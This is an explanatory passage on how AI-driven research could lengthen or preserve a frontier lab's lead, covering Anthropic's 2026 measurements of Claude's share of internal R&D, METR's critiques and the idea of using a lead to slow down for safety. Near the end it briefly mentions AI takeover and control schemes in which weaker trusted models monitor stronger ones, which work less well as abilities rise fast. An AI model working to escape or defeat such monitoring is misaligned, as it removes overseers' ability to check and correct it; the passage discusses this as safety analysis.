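AI systems that do research might have the same effect if the leader doesn't share them and the follower can't get equally good ones. In the example below, a follower is four months behind when AI doubles the leader's research speed. The follower reaches the same level of AI four months later. Its research speed then either doubles too or, because it has too little compute to run enough copies, rises to only 1.5 times the old pace. The table gives the gap in months of progress at the old pace.

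| Months after the leader speeds up | Gap if the follower also doubles | Clock-time lead | Gap if the follower reaches 1.5 times | Clock-time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 months | 4 | 4 months |
| 4 | 8 | 4 months | 8 | 5.3 months |
| 16 | 8 | 4 months | 14 | 9.3 months |

If the follower doubles too, the gap in ability doubles, but the follower is never more than four months behind. Research done by AI doesn't by itself lengthen a lead measured in time. But it could keep the lead from shrinking, because more of the leader's progress would come from its own AI and less from public research.

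Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic expects the pace of progress to depend almost entirely on available compute if models learn to improve themselves fully. A company with twice its rival's compute would then have a lasting advantage in speed, unless further improvements became so hard to find that extra compute helped little.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, separates three feedback loops, in which AI could improve AI software, design better chips, or help build more chip factories. Forethought expects AI to automate the faster loops earlier. If AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, Forethought expects mostly software to drive the acceleration, which would raise the risk that one company or government gains a decisive advantage. If AI reaches that point later,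 Forethought expects slower progress and a bigger role for chip production. A company can run the software loop mostly in-house, whereas producing chips takes suppliers in many countries.

### How much research AI did in 2026

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Anthropic rated its research tasks on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where AI works on its own. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and Anthropic says Claude "leads" such work.

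According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model chose the rating. Because Claude models were judging Claude's own contribution, the jump from February is more informative than the exact percentage.

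The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be larger, because AI also speeds up the tasks it shares with people. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, so writing more of the code with AI might not speed up research much.

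Kwa (2026), of METR, tried to estimate the speed-up from code instead. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming each line was as useful as before, he calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled how much each researcher gets done. Some of his colleagues disagree, and AI may write longer code for the same job.

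Anthropic estimates that its models are improving 1.7 times as fast as before, and METR estimates 1.9 times, so neither figure establishes a doubling. Researchers can also become twice as productive without models improving twice as fast, because their experiments still have to wait for compute.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the staff survey was weak evidence, partly because the sample was small, and that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. In November METR had much better access but found that many of the private figures could be read in several ways, and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too.

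*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 workshop report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, warned that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and said that nearly all the evidence came from what companies chose to release. Estimating how long a lead will last requires missing evidence about rivals, because Anthropic's lead would grow only if its rivals sped up less than it did. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* reports that Anthropic has urged other developers to publish measurements like its own.

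### Using a lead to slow down

A leader can also use its lead to be cautious. Kokotajlo suggested in 2019 that a project that had made its AI safe might not want to take over the world even if it could, and might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects. More modestly, a leader could delay its next model while it tests the current one.

The size of the lead limits the delay. If a follower *L* months behind keeps up its pace, a leader that slows to a fraction *s* of the same pace will stay ahead for

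*L* / (1 − *s*)

months. With a four-month lead, it can stop for four months, run at half speed for eight, or at three-quarters speed for 16. In each case it gives up four months of progress. The follower may also slow down if it has been learning from the leader's models, which would buy the leader more time.

Anthropic has made the length of its lead part of its safety rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how it handles dangerous models. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but under the version that took effect in February 2026, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, 2026, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). The condition makes commercial sense, but a company with a rival close behind may be the one that most needs to be careful.

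Closed developers overtook one another within weeks in early 2026, so a leading company that stopped alone would soon lose first place. If all the American developers slowed together, they could use their lead over China, which averaged seven months in Epoch AI's comparison. Gaining a year or two would require Chinese developers to slow down too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for coordinated slowdowns to allow more time for safety measures, according to Yeni Şafak. Anthropic said it would expect its automation figures to change if developers coordinated.

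Extra time helps only if people use it for safety. Mint reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in one week of July went to safety work. According to IT之家, Anthropic says this figure understates the effort because safety research often needs less compute than training leading models.

How far ahead a company is in time matters more for caution than how far ahead it is in ideas. When progress is ten times as fast, AI may be able to do a year's worth of safety research in five weeks, but a regulator still has only five weeks to read it. Forethought also argues that the most workable ways to prevent an AI takeover have weaker, trusted models monitor stronger ones, which works less well if abilities rise quickly. A company that is far ahead in ideas but only weeks ahead in time would have a very capable system and little time to check it.

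Kokotajlo's more recent proposals rely less on any one project's lead. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes "AI 2040", a plan he wrote with several co-authors to delay AI far more capable than people. Under the plan, the US and China would be highly transparent with each other about AI research so that neither feels it has to race. That would reduce the fear of a secret breakthrough, but it would also mean giving up the hoarded ideas that his 2019 argument depended on.
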